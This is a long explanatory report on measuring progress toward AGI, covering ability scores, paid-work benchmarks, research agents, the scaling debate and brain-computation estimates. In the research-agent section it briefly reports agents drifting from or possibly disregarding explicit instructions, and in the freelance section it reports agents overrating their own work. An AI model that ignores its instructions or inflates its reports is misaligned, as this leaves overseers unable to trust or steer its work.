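| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 | Mostly invented answers |
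| Vision | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, part of perception |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, the sounds within words |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Each ability consists of smaller ones that are scored separately. In vision, for example, GPT-5 got 2 of 4 points for perception, 2 of 3 for generating images and video, 0 of 2 for visual reasoning and 0 of 1 for scanning a complex scene. Graders choose tasks that fit each description and judge the answers themselves, rather than using a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but two graders can reach different totals, so the second digit of 57% doesn't mean much.

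GPT-5 lost 43 points, only ten of them for storing memories. Sixteen involved pictures or sound. The scores date from October 2025, and some are out of date. For instance, GPT-5 scored zero for inferring an unstated rule from simple feedback, but Astra did something very similar in ARC Prize's games in September 2026.

### Should one zero count so heavily?

Adding up the ten scores lets a point gained in history make up for a point lost on memory. GPT-5's scores of 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 add up to 57, an average of 5.7 out of 10. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the product zero whatever the other scores are, so GPT-5's geometric mean is zero.

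*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a measure between these two, based on a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. Each average is calculated by raising every score to the power p, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/p. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is even more sensitive to low scores. Fourati's measure is the mean of all these averages from p = −1 to p = 1. A system with the same score on every ability gets that score at every p, while an uneven system's average drops as p falls.

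In Fourati's table, GPT-5's score starts at 58%, one percentage point above the original figure. It drops to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and zero by p = −0.5, which gives a coherence-based score of 24%. GPT-4's coherence-based score is 7%.

The geometric mean at p = 0 is 16% rather than zero because Fourati replaces any zero score with one millionth. Otherwise, a single zero would make the whole mean zero. The result depends heavily on the replacement value. With GPT-5's published scores written as fractions of 1, a floor of one millionth gives a geometric mean of about 15%, and a floor of one hundredth gives about 39%. On a memory test marked out of ten, either floor would be almost indistinguishable from zero.

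A small gain in memory can raise the coherence-based score much more than the ordinary average. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on storing memories and matches GPT-5 on everything else. The ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, and the coherence-based score, by the same formula, would rise from 24% to about 54%.

The argument for a strict measure is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory and learning needs lasting memories, so a system may be only as capable as its weakest part allows. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They compare intelligence to an engine limited by its worst component, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability because a system with a high total can still have a kind of amnesia.

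Fourati adds that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the second version of the ARC puzzles, closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the 24% figure, because an ARC score depends on how hard the puzzles are, and there is no reason it should equal an average over ten abilities.

Strict measures also give odd results for people. Someone who has been deaf from birth and gets full marks on the other nine abilities scores 90% by addition, zero by the geometric mean and about 38% by Fourati's measure. Yet nobody would say that this person lacks general intelligence. Sign language and reading do for them most of what speech does for others. A zero should count heavily only if nothing else can replace the missing ability. For an AI system without lasting memory, possible substitutes are notes, longer inputs and search.

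### Notes instead of memory

Hendrycks and colleagues divide memory storage into associations (which name goes with which face), meaning (what happened in last weekend's film) and exact wording (a grocery list). A system that saves notes, as the forgetful prover might, could pass many tests of these kinds of memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of workaround a "capability contortion", a strength that covers for a weakness. Models with long contexts can take in an entire codebase, but the researchers consider this inefficient and expensive. They argue that it can overload the model's attention and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Search tools let a model look up facts in documents, including private ones, but retrieving facts is not the same as learning from experience.

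The gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that notes lose some information. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents keep a research log over several days. The log didn't stop the agents from drifting away from explicit instructions, such as how long to explore before writing, though they may have disregarded the instructions rather than forgotten them.

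Notes work well for facts and rules but less well for skills. Someone who spends a month answering a company's phones gets better at hearing when a customer is about to cancel, but could write down little of what they learned. A model with frozen weights handles its thousandth call with the same abilities as its first, plus its notes. That may be enough for a job that consists of following written procedures.

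Nobody can yet measure well how far current models fall short at continual learning. Burnell and colleagues note that tests of learning are scarce, and ARC-AGI-3 tests it only until the game ends. The best evidence that the models lack continual learning is that their weights normally stay fixed after training.

A model may also have the knowledge but fail to retrieve it accurately. GPT-5 got none of the 4 points for avoiding invented answers. One sample question is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. Web search reduces such errors when the facts are online and the model detects that it needs to check.

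### How much practice does a system need?

By the age of 13, a child has heard about 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much language. At least for learning to talk, children therefore have far better sample efficiency, which means they need less data or practice to reach a given level of skill.

The comparison somewhat favours the child, who also sees, touches and asks questions, and is born with a brain shaped by evolution. The model also learns far more than a child does, including law, chemistry and several programming languages. But a gap of 100,000 times is still hard to explain by these differences, since a child can learn to speak in sentences without learning any of those subjects.

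The gap can disappear once training is over, as Astra's efficient play in ARC Prize's games showed. A model can also read the manual for an unfamiliar tool and use the tool straight away. Longer contexts help because they hold more examples, but the model will have to read the manual again next time. A model that learns quickly from a page of instructions may still need vast amounts of data to acquire a new kind of skill, such as moving a hand, for which the internet has far less data than it has text.

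### Space and physical work

GPT-5 could describe everyday pictures much better than it could reason about them. It scored zero on visual reasoning, which covers recognising a rotated shape, working out which flat pattern folds into a cube, reading charts, and choosing the path a zip must take to close a suitcase.

Design work makes greater demands on the same abilities. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including architecture and 3D modelling. In some early failures, the appearance of a house changed from one 3D view to another. By July 2026 the drawings were better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project that called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best of the three AI models shown, though its work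 still wasn't good enough for a client to accept. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a misshapen block without textures.

These agents could use more than 30 professional programs, including the 3D modelling tools Blender and FreeCAD. Such software makes the problem much smaller, because it keeps a shape consistent from every angle once the geometry is right. The agent still has to enter the right geometry and notice when the result looks wrong.

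Physical work is harder to assess because the Remote Labor Index excludes it, and so do Hendrycks and colleagues. Some older proposed AGI tests require a body. The AGI Society lists Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine must go into an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee.

Driving is one physical task on which AI systems have been compared directly with people. The AGI Society points to research by the robotaxi company Waymo that compares its cars' crash rates with human benchmarks. Driving is a narrow skill, however, and even a perfect record wouldn't show that the same system could load a dishwasher.

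### Finishing a paid job

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is also the most direct test of whether AI can finish a job that someone has paid for. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. They vote on whether the work passes, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The evaluators agree about 94% of the time.

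In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, and by July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. A ranking dated 10 November puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra completed 20.8%.

The Center for AI Safety, which developed the test with Scale AI, says the score doubles every three months, and the two endpoints match that rate. Welingelichte Kringen points out that this pace can't last much longer, because the score can't exceed 100 percent.

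Better models explain only part of the rise. The first agents could spend at most $30 on each project. In July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, with up to 24 hours per project. The Center for AI Safety had also added a second agent as a critic. It opens the finished files, checks them against the brief and sends the work back for revision. This improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

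AI critics can't yet reliably judge whether work is acceptable, though. The Center built an automated evaluator and tuned it on older models until it agreed with human evaluators overall, but it passed far too many projects by newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. To evaluate a 3D model properly, the evaluator has to open it in the right program and look around, which AI agents do badly. A company that used an AI system to check this kind of AI work would accept a lot of work that its clients would refuse.

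A human freelancer might not score 100% either, so 41.3% shouldn't be read as 41.3% of human level. Each project is judged against one professional's accepted work, which a second professional wouldn't always match. Scale AI's description gives no figure for how often one would. The freelancers are also specialists, and hardly anyone could design a ring, animate an advertisement and draw a floor plan to a professional standard. An agent that completes 41% of such varied projects therefore has a wider range than almost any single freelancer, but it is much less dependable than a freelancer working in their own field.

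The length of a job is a poor guide to whether an AI system can do it. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, which holds reasonably well in software. But on the Remote Labor Index, the models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. They couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A long time horizon in software is therefore weak evidence that a model can do other kinds of office work.

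The best models also fail often on other tests of computer work. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9%, Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and Astra passed 42.6%. Their average scores were much higher, between 71% and 78%, so the models often seem to do most of a task but fall short on some part of it. OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, possibly because it used a different version or harness. Astra's scores on OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench fit the same pattern.

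Even a perfect score on tests like these wouldn't mean that AI could replace the people who do the work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests and found that the tasks were well defined and relatively self-contained. In the Remote Labor Index, somebody has already found out what the client wants and collected the files. The test also excludes projects that involve talking to the client or whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

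### Open-ended research

Research projects are less clearly defined than freelance ones, and part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on such work, using the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, whose answers could not be found online. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The team gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers had supplied the questions after spending months on them, and they reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

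The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done essentially all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, though most of them correctly expected the papers to fail.

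The agents failed because of poor judgment. They began with sensible hypotheses, much like those of the original authors, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on its approach after five. Both wrote papers reporting that something didn't work, without enough evidence to show it. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general conclusion "a huge leap". Each agent used less than half of its budget for model calls, although the team had encouraged them to spend it.

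Tools helped surprisingly little. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, whose reports contained many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better data or a different approach. The critic in the freelance projects was more useful, probably because a faulty drawing can be corrected piece by piece, while a badly designed study may have to be started again.

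Other AI-written papers have done better. A system from the company Sakana wrote three papers for a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. A paper by Intology's system Zochi, prepared with some human help, was accepted at a major language conference the same year. Kirgis and colleagues think such results are weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Peer review also depends partly on luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

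The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues also has weaknesses. The study covered only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The original authors had also had months to work, while the AI system had six days. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness had nearly all the same problems, so they weren't specific to Opus 4.8, but there are now more capable models than either.

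A paper at a leading conference is also a very high standard for general intelligence, since most well-educated adults couldn't write one. But some of the agents' mistakes had nothing to do with expertise. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread.

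## Would more scale close the gap, or is a mechanism missing?

More computing power and longer training may well improve a model's bathroom plans, but it is less clear that they would give it a lasting memory. People who expect scale to produce AGI think the systems of 2026 already have roughly the right design, and that more data and more training compute (the total FLOP used in training) will supply most of what they lack. Their critics think the design lacks a mechanism, and that making the model larger would not add it.

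### The case for scale

The first of the argument's three premises is that performance rises predictably with compute and data. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Over a wide range, loss falls as a power law, in proportion to compute raised to a small negative exponent. If the exponent is -0.05, ten times the compute reduces the loss to 89% of its original value, and a hundred times reduces it to 79%. The curve is smooth enough that developers can use small trial models to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. But halving the loss at this exponent takes about a million times the compute.

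Lower loss does not guarantee new abilities, so the argument also depends on evidence that abilities once thought out of reach have appeared as models grew. Astra's results in mathematics and on unfamiliar games are the strongest recent examples. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a similar trend at work, telling an interviewer that new releases had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80% (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*). This is the impression of someone whose company sells the models, and independent tests of paid work give lower figures.

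The third premise is that developers have found new ways to use compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make success more likely. Reasoning models also produce long stretches of working before they answer. A shortage of fresh text therefore need not stop progress. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that worries about data were partly true but that known techniques still had plenty of room to improve. Brockman adds that the methods help each other, because a model with better initial training makes fewer mistakes when it later learns by trial and error.

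Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. We can't infer from a curve for predicting text how a system will do at something training never exercises, such as getting better at one job over a month.

Marcus disputes the first premise. He says scaling laws are empirical observations like Moore's law, the old trend in chip density, "and Moore's Law ran out". In a talk in October 2025 he offered Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as signs that the trend was already fading. Later evidence counts against that reading, since by METR's measure newer models can complete much longer tasks than GPT-5 could. He is still right that a trend can hold for years and then stop. Demand for electricity might stop this one. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that expanding reinforcement learning by as much again as companies had already expanded it would take five times the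 world's annual electricity generation. His estimate assumes that methods don't become more efficient, but they usually do.

The word "scaling" can also be used too broadly. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation". If every improvement counts as scaling, nothing could show that scaling had failed. The claim is only worth testing in a narrower form: that the same basic design and training methods will reach AGI with more compute.

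### Frozen weights

People most often name continual learning as the missing mechanism. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, explains why a model can't simply keep training while people use it. A network stores what it knows across the same weights, so adjusting them to teach it something new also disturbs what it knew before. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and large language models have it too. *CLaaS*, a paper discussed below, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as models grow, which weakens the case for scale.

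The brain seems to avoid the problem by dividing the work between two regions. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap very little. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes its connections slowly, more like a network in training. Nothing in a standard language model does the job of the hippocampus. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that developers would not solve within a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed.

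One reply is that a model can learn from its context and its notes without changing its weights. This works better for facts than for skills, as the example of answering a company's phones suggested. Another reply is that the problem will turn out to be easy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that his company had some evidence of this, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Papers from the summer of 2026 still treat forgetting as an open problem, so Douglas's prediction looks doubtful, although a company could have an unpublished solution.

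A company might also have a way for its models to keep learning after release and choose not to use it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) says the main drawback of updating a released model is "loss of certification", not GPU time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one particular set of weights, so they no longer cover a model that changes every day. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer, makes the same point in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." So frozen weights in products are weaker evidence of a technical barrier than they seem.

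### Letting a finished model learn

IBM's article sorts the older remedies into three kinds. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training. A second kind adds capacity for each new skill. The third, regularisation, makes important weights harder to move. Its best-known version, DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to the old task. During new training, it penalises each weight by that importance times the square of the distance the weight has moved.

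Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) focuses instead on how often each part of a model changes. In an ordinary language model, the context changes with every token, and the weights never change after training. Google's researchers built a prototype, Hope, that adds several speeds in between. It has a series of memory blocks, each a small network with its own weights and update interval. A block with an interval of 100 tokens collects the corrections from those tokens and then applies them together, while a slower block might wait for 10,000. The fast blocks follow the immediate situation and the slow ones keep more stable patterns, so a slower block may retain something that a fast one loses.

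IBM reports that Hope predicted text better than a standard model and several rivals, and that it beat some of them at finding a fact buried in a long document. These are good results for a new design, but reading a long document is a much smaller task than learning a trade. Goodhart says the results do not solve the problem of forgetting, though he thinks spreading updates over several timescales can reduce it.

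*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers trained twenty facts into Qwen3 models one at a time, so each new fact went into weights that the earlier ones had already altered. After adding later facts, they tested whether the models could still use earlier ones to answer questions held back from training. Models can recite even a newly learned fact more easily than they can use it. Later training made them worse at using old facts but did not always erase those facts completely. Sometimes a model that could no longer answer correctly still gave the fact a higher probability than it had before learning it. This kind of forgetting is partly a failure of retrieval, which may be easier to fix than a real loss. However, the test covered only twenty facts, far fewer than a person has to learn in a new job.

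*CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that learns from its own work. The model answers requests through an ordinary chat interface, and the environment returns feedback on each attempt. The system stores the attempts in a buffer and updates the model's weights by reinforcement learning. It trains on older attempts as well as new ones, which gets more use out of each attempt and guards against forgetting.

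Other researchers leave the weights frozen. The agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) instead draw on a store of lessons from feedback. With four attempts at each of tasks 55 to 77, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts without a store and 22 with one. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from 13 to 19. Stored lessons evidently help, and they seem to help the weaker model more, but even with them both models failed at least three-quarters of the time.

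*In-Cell Learning* describes a way for a running model to learn without changing the file that people tested and approved. A compressed model file stores each weight as one of a few codes, so each code covers a range of values. The method lets each weight move only within its range, and the paper includes a proof that training cannot push it outside. But people approve a model because of how it behaves, and a model that has learned something behaves differently even if its file is the same.

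### Too much practice

Another argument is that models can learn, but far too slowly. The usual example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large set of human games and then played against versions of itself for the equivalent of about 60,000 years. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have 23 years of practice, about 1/2,600 as much.

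Developers can close a gap of that size where data are easy to generate, as in a game that a computer can play against itself. But there are very few recordings of psychotherapy sessions or private business negotiations, and nobody can generate thousands of years of them. Conditions also change. Some top StarCraft players suspected they had begun to beat AlphaStar because they played it repeatedly and learned its habits, while it did not adapt to theirs.

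The figure of 2,600 overstates the difference because it compares the practice of a whole population of programs with that of one person, who also starts with an evolved brain. A language model is more like the person than AlphaStar was, because it brings wide knowledge to each new task, as Astra did to ARC Prize's games.

Sceptics could still say in late 2025 that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any science. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts have made that claim out of date, at least for the results with machine-checked proofs, but they don't refute the argument about practice. In mathematics, as in StarCraft, a computer can check an answer without waiting for events in the real world, so a model can practise almost without limit. A therapist may wait months to find out whether a treatment worked. If the argument is right, progress should be fastest where checking is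 quick and easy, and much slower elsewhere. The weak results on open-ended research fit this pattern.

### Knowing the physical world

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that larger language models alone would never reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He thinks that even unlimited text would leave out most of what people know about the physical world.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) gives a fuller version of this argument in a report on the future of the field. Writers leave out what everybody knows, so the most ordinary facts about objects rarely appear in print. Video shows more, but watching doesn't teach a system how to act. A system that only observes learns which things tend to occur together, while one that acts can change something and see whether the effect follows. The AAAI also concedes that a body is enough to acquire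 causal knowledge in this way but isn't strictly necessary, which weakens the argument.

In a 2022 interview, LeCun predicted that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering this question correctly. Text evidently contains more physics than he thought, though he could reply that describing an object's motion is much easier than handling the object. GPT-5's score of zero on visual reasoning and the misshapen 3D bathroom are better evidence for his view than the table example.

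His more recent work identifies a different gap. In March 2026 he, Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik proposed a three-part design, described in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*. System A learns by observing and copes well with huge amounts of data, but it can't separate cause from correlation. System B learns by acting, so it discovers real consequences, but it needs an enormous number of trials. In animals the two kinds of learning constantly help each other, since what an animal sees guides its movements and its movements give it useful things to see. System M would decide when to watch, when to act and what to attend to. Engineers currently make those decisions when they collect data and retrain the model.

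LeCun also helped develop a world model that keeps adapting after training, according to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026). A robot may practise for millions of steps and then meet different lighting or an object lighter than it expected. The new model responds to such mismatches while it is planning. The argument about the physical world therefore overlaps with the one about frozen weights, because a system that could correct its picture of the world as it went along would need a less complete one at the start.

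### Recombining and learning

Chollet objects that a language model mostly reuses what it has seen. He has compared it to a large library of small programs absorbed from its training text. A prompt retrieves a program, or a blend of several, and applies it. A truly new task needs a new program, and enlarging the library doesn't help if nothing in the system can write one. He has said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark that *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisited this October.

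His puzzles tested the objection, and for several years the results supported it. GPT-3 solved none of the first set in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger effort, solved about 5% in 2024. Reasoning models then solved nearly all of them. Astra later did well at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, especially when the harness preserved its reasoning.

Both sides can find support in this history. Chollet was right that larger models trained only to predict text would not get far. Training models to work through a problem, trying ideas and discarding them, raised the scores. That process looks a lot like writing a new program, so Chollet can call it the missing mechanism. Defenders of scale can answer that the mechanism was a language model with another kind of training and more time to think, and that it took only a few years to arrive.

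The strong version of the objection, that such models can only recombine known patterns, is now hard to defend. A definition of "recombine" broad enough to cover Astra's play would probably also cover a person solving the same game. A weaker version still holds, that the model can solve a new problem without acquiring a new skill, because it loses whatever it worked out once the game ends.

### What the brain has

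Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety, and Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, base their arguments on the brain. Byrnes divides it into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything it knows. The other, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, is built largely by the genes and steers the learning by making things feel good or bad. Marblestone suspects that much of the brain's evolved complexity lies in these training signals. They may differ from one brain region to another and change with age, so that an infant attends to faces and voices when they are most useful to learn from. A language model, by contrast, is first trained on one simple target, predicting the next token, and then on rewards that its developers choose.

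If this is right, it might explain why a child can learn to talk from so little language. The best reply is that text already records what people found worth noticing, so a model can benefit from human curiosity without having any. Nobody has tested the argument decisively. One test would be to train a network of ordinary design with brain-like training signals and see whether it can learn a language from as few words as a child hears.

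Marcus argues from psychology that the mind has parts that work in different ways, so a single method of predicting sequences can't do everything. Buntz contrasts this with Brockman's bet on one model for speech, images and text. Marcus prefers hybrids and specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Richard Sutton has publicly praised Marcus for his criticism of language models, even though Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods that exploit more computing power win in the end. The two positions are compatible, since someone can believe in computing power and still think language models are the wrong use of it.

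### What researchers said in 2025

AAAI also surveyed its community for the report. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents. 67% worked mainly in universities, 19% were in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems, where AAAI warned of self-selection bias. If the AGI questions attracted similar shares, the 76% is based on the answers of about 150 to 260 people.

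*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the results of surveys like this depend on who answers and how the question is worded, and that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. This survey could be biased in the other direction, because most academics can't afford to train frontier models and may prefer approaches they can work on.

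The question's wording matters more. TechSpot said the question was about adding computing power and data to current models, but "current AI approaches" covers every approach, including robotics and reinforcement learning. "Scaling up" leaves out new ideas, so a researcher who expected one new idea to produce AGI by 2028 should have answered "very unlikely". The result is therefore evidence that researchers thought something was missing, but it is little evidence of how long they thought it would take to find.

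The panel listed what it considered missing in early 2025: long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory for events, causal reasoning and experience of the real world. Models have since made large gains on long tasks, at least in software, but much less visible progress on continual learning. Over 60% of those who answered the questions on reasoning also thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Astra's record makes that estimate look too high, although both mathematicians and models now rely on symbolic proof checkers to confirm their results.

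### Hassabis's list

In January 2026 Hassabis said that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", even though he runs one of the largest efforts to scale up AI and has a strong incentive to say that scale is enough. He told Kantrowitz that these breakthroughs would probably involve continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context (keeping the important things instead of everything), and long-term reasoning and planning.

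A month later, in New Delhi, Hassabis added consistency to the list of what current systems lack. According to Sharma in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, he said that a model that wins a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad can still get elementary questions wrong if they are phrased in a certain way. Human experts rarely fail at easy versions of their own subject. He also thinks AGI requires a high order of creativity. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) quotes him on the difference between solving a conjecture and asking the right question. The creativity requirement is part of his unusually strict definition of AGI, which demands the abilities of an Einstein or a Mozart and which most people would not meet.

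He thinks DeepMind's best lead on continual learning is AlphaZero, which taught itself board games by playing them, but he does not know whether the technique will carry over to the real world, which is much messier than games. He calls Google's Personal Intelligence feature, which gives its assistant access to a user's own data, "baby steps", and wants learning that changes the model itself.

He disagrees with LeCun about what to do with language models. He is sure that large language models will be a key component of AGI but unsure whether they will be all of it. By October he had moved his date for AGI earlier, as Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports. The problems he had listed in April were nearly the same as in January, so he seems to have become more confident that researchers can solve them soon, without claiming that they have.

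### Results that would favour each side

The most serious gap is in learning over time, so a one-day test can't settle the question, however hard it is. A better test would give models and people the same unfamiliar job for a month and compare their work in the fourth week with their work in the first.

If later models of the present design, with frozen weights and ordinary notes, improved over a month about as much as people do, the missing-mechanism view would lose its best argument. The case for scale would also be stronger if each larger model needed fewer examples to learn a skill far from anything on the internet, such as operating an obscure machine.

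The opposite result would be that each new release is better at everything on its first day than the last one was, but no better on its thirtieth day than on its first. A fair comparison between two models with the same budget would be even stronger evidence. If a smaller model that could update its own weights kept improving, and a larger one with fixed weights did not, the missing mechanism would matter more than size.

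For now, Hassabis's middle position fits the evidence best. Language models can do much more than LeCun and Chollet expected, so they are probably not a dead end. But some of the largest gains came from new kinds of training, and making models larger has not fixed forgetting. If a small change to the standard design fixes it next year, the two sides will disagree about whether that change counts as a breakthrough or as engineering.

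## How much computation does a human brain perform?

People who disagree about whether more computing power would produce AGI can at least look at one general intelligence that already works, the human brain. If we knew how much computation it performs, we would have some idea of how powerful a computer has to be. Published estimates run from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ FLOP/s. (10¹² is a one followed by twelve zeros, or a trillion, and adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten.)

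Much of that spread comes from people answering different questions. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to simulate a brain at several levels of detail. Their estimates range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. These figures don't conflict, but the second has little to do with AGI. An AGI wouldn't need to simulate a brain's molecules, just as a program can do everything a pocket calculator does without simulating the calculator's atoms.

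For AGI, the question that matters is how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does. Carlsmith (2020) tries to answer it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He warns that his numbers are back-of-the-envelope calculations in a field that is far from settled.

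### Bricks and steel

Carlsmith compares the problem to working out whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river. The only bridge you know of is an old one nearby. If it contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough. But that may not be the minimum, because a better design might need half as many.

Now suppose the old bridge is made of steel. You could still try to estimate how many bricks would do the job of each steel beam. But the question of how many bricks the whole bridge is "equivalent" to has no answer until the person asking explains what they want to know.

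Like the steel bridge, the brain does not work by multiplying and adding numbers, so "the brain's FLOP/s" has no single meaning. Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can perform, given the right software. His estimates don't address how to create that software, which might be extremely hard. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough.

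### Spikes crossing synapses

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts in just enough detail to reproduce its abilities. A process inside a cell can affect those abilities only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets the signals right can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. He adds up the computation needed for ordinary signalling between neurons, for learning, and for any other kinds of signalling.

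For ordinary signalling, he first estimates how many spikes arrive at synapses each second. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total.

The average firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates of the brain's computation assumed an average of about that. But spikes use energy, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated the real average in the cortex at 0.16. Recordings may also exaggerate the rate because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

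Multiplying the two low figures gives 10¹³ spikes through synapses per second, and multiplying the two high ones gives 10¹⁵.

When a spike arrives at a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can do this with one addition, which is one FLOP. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike is either there or not.

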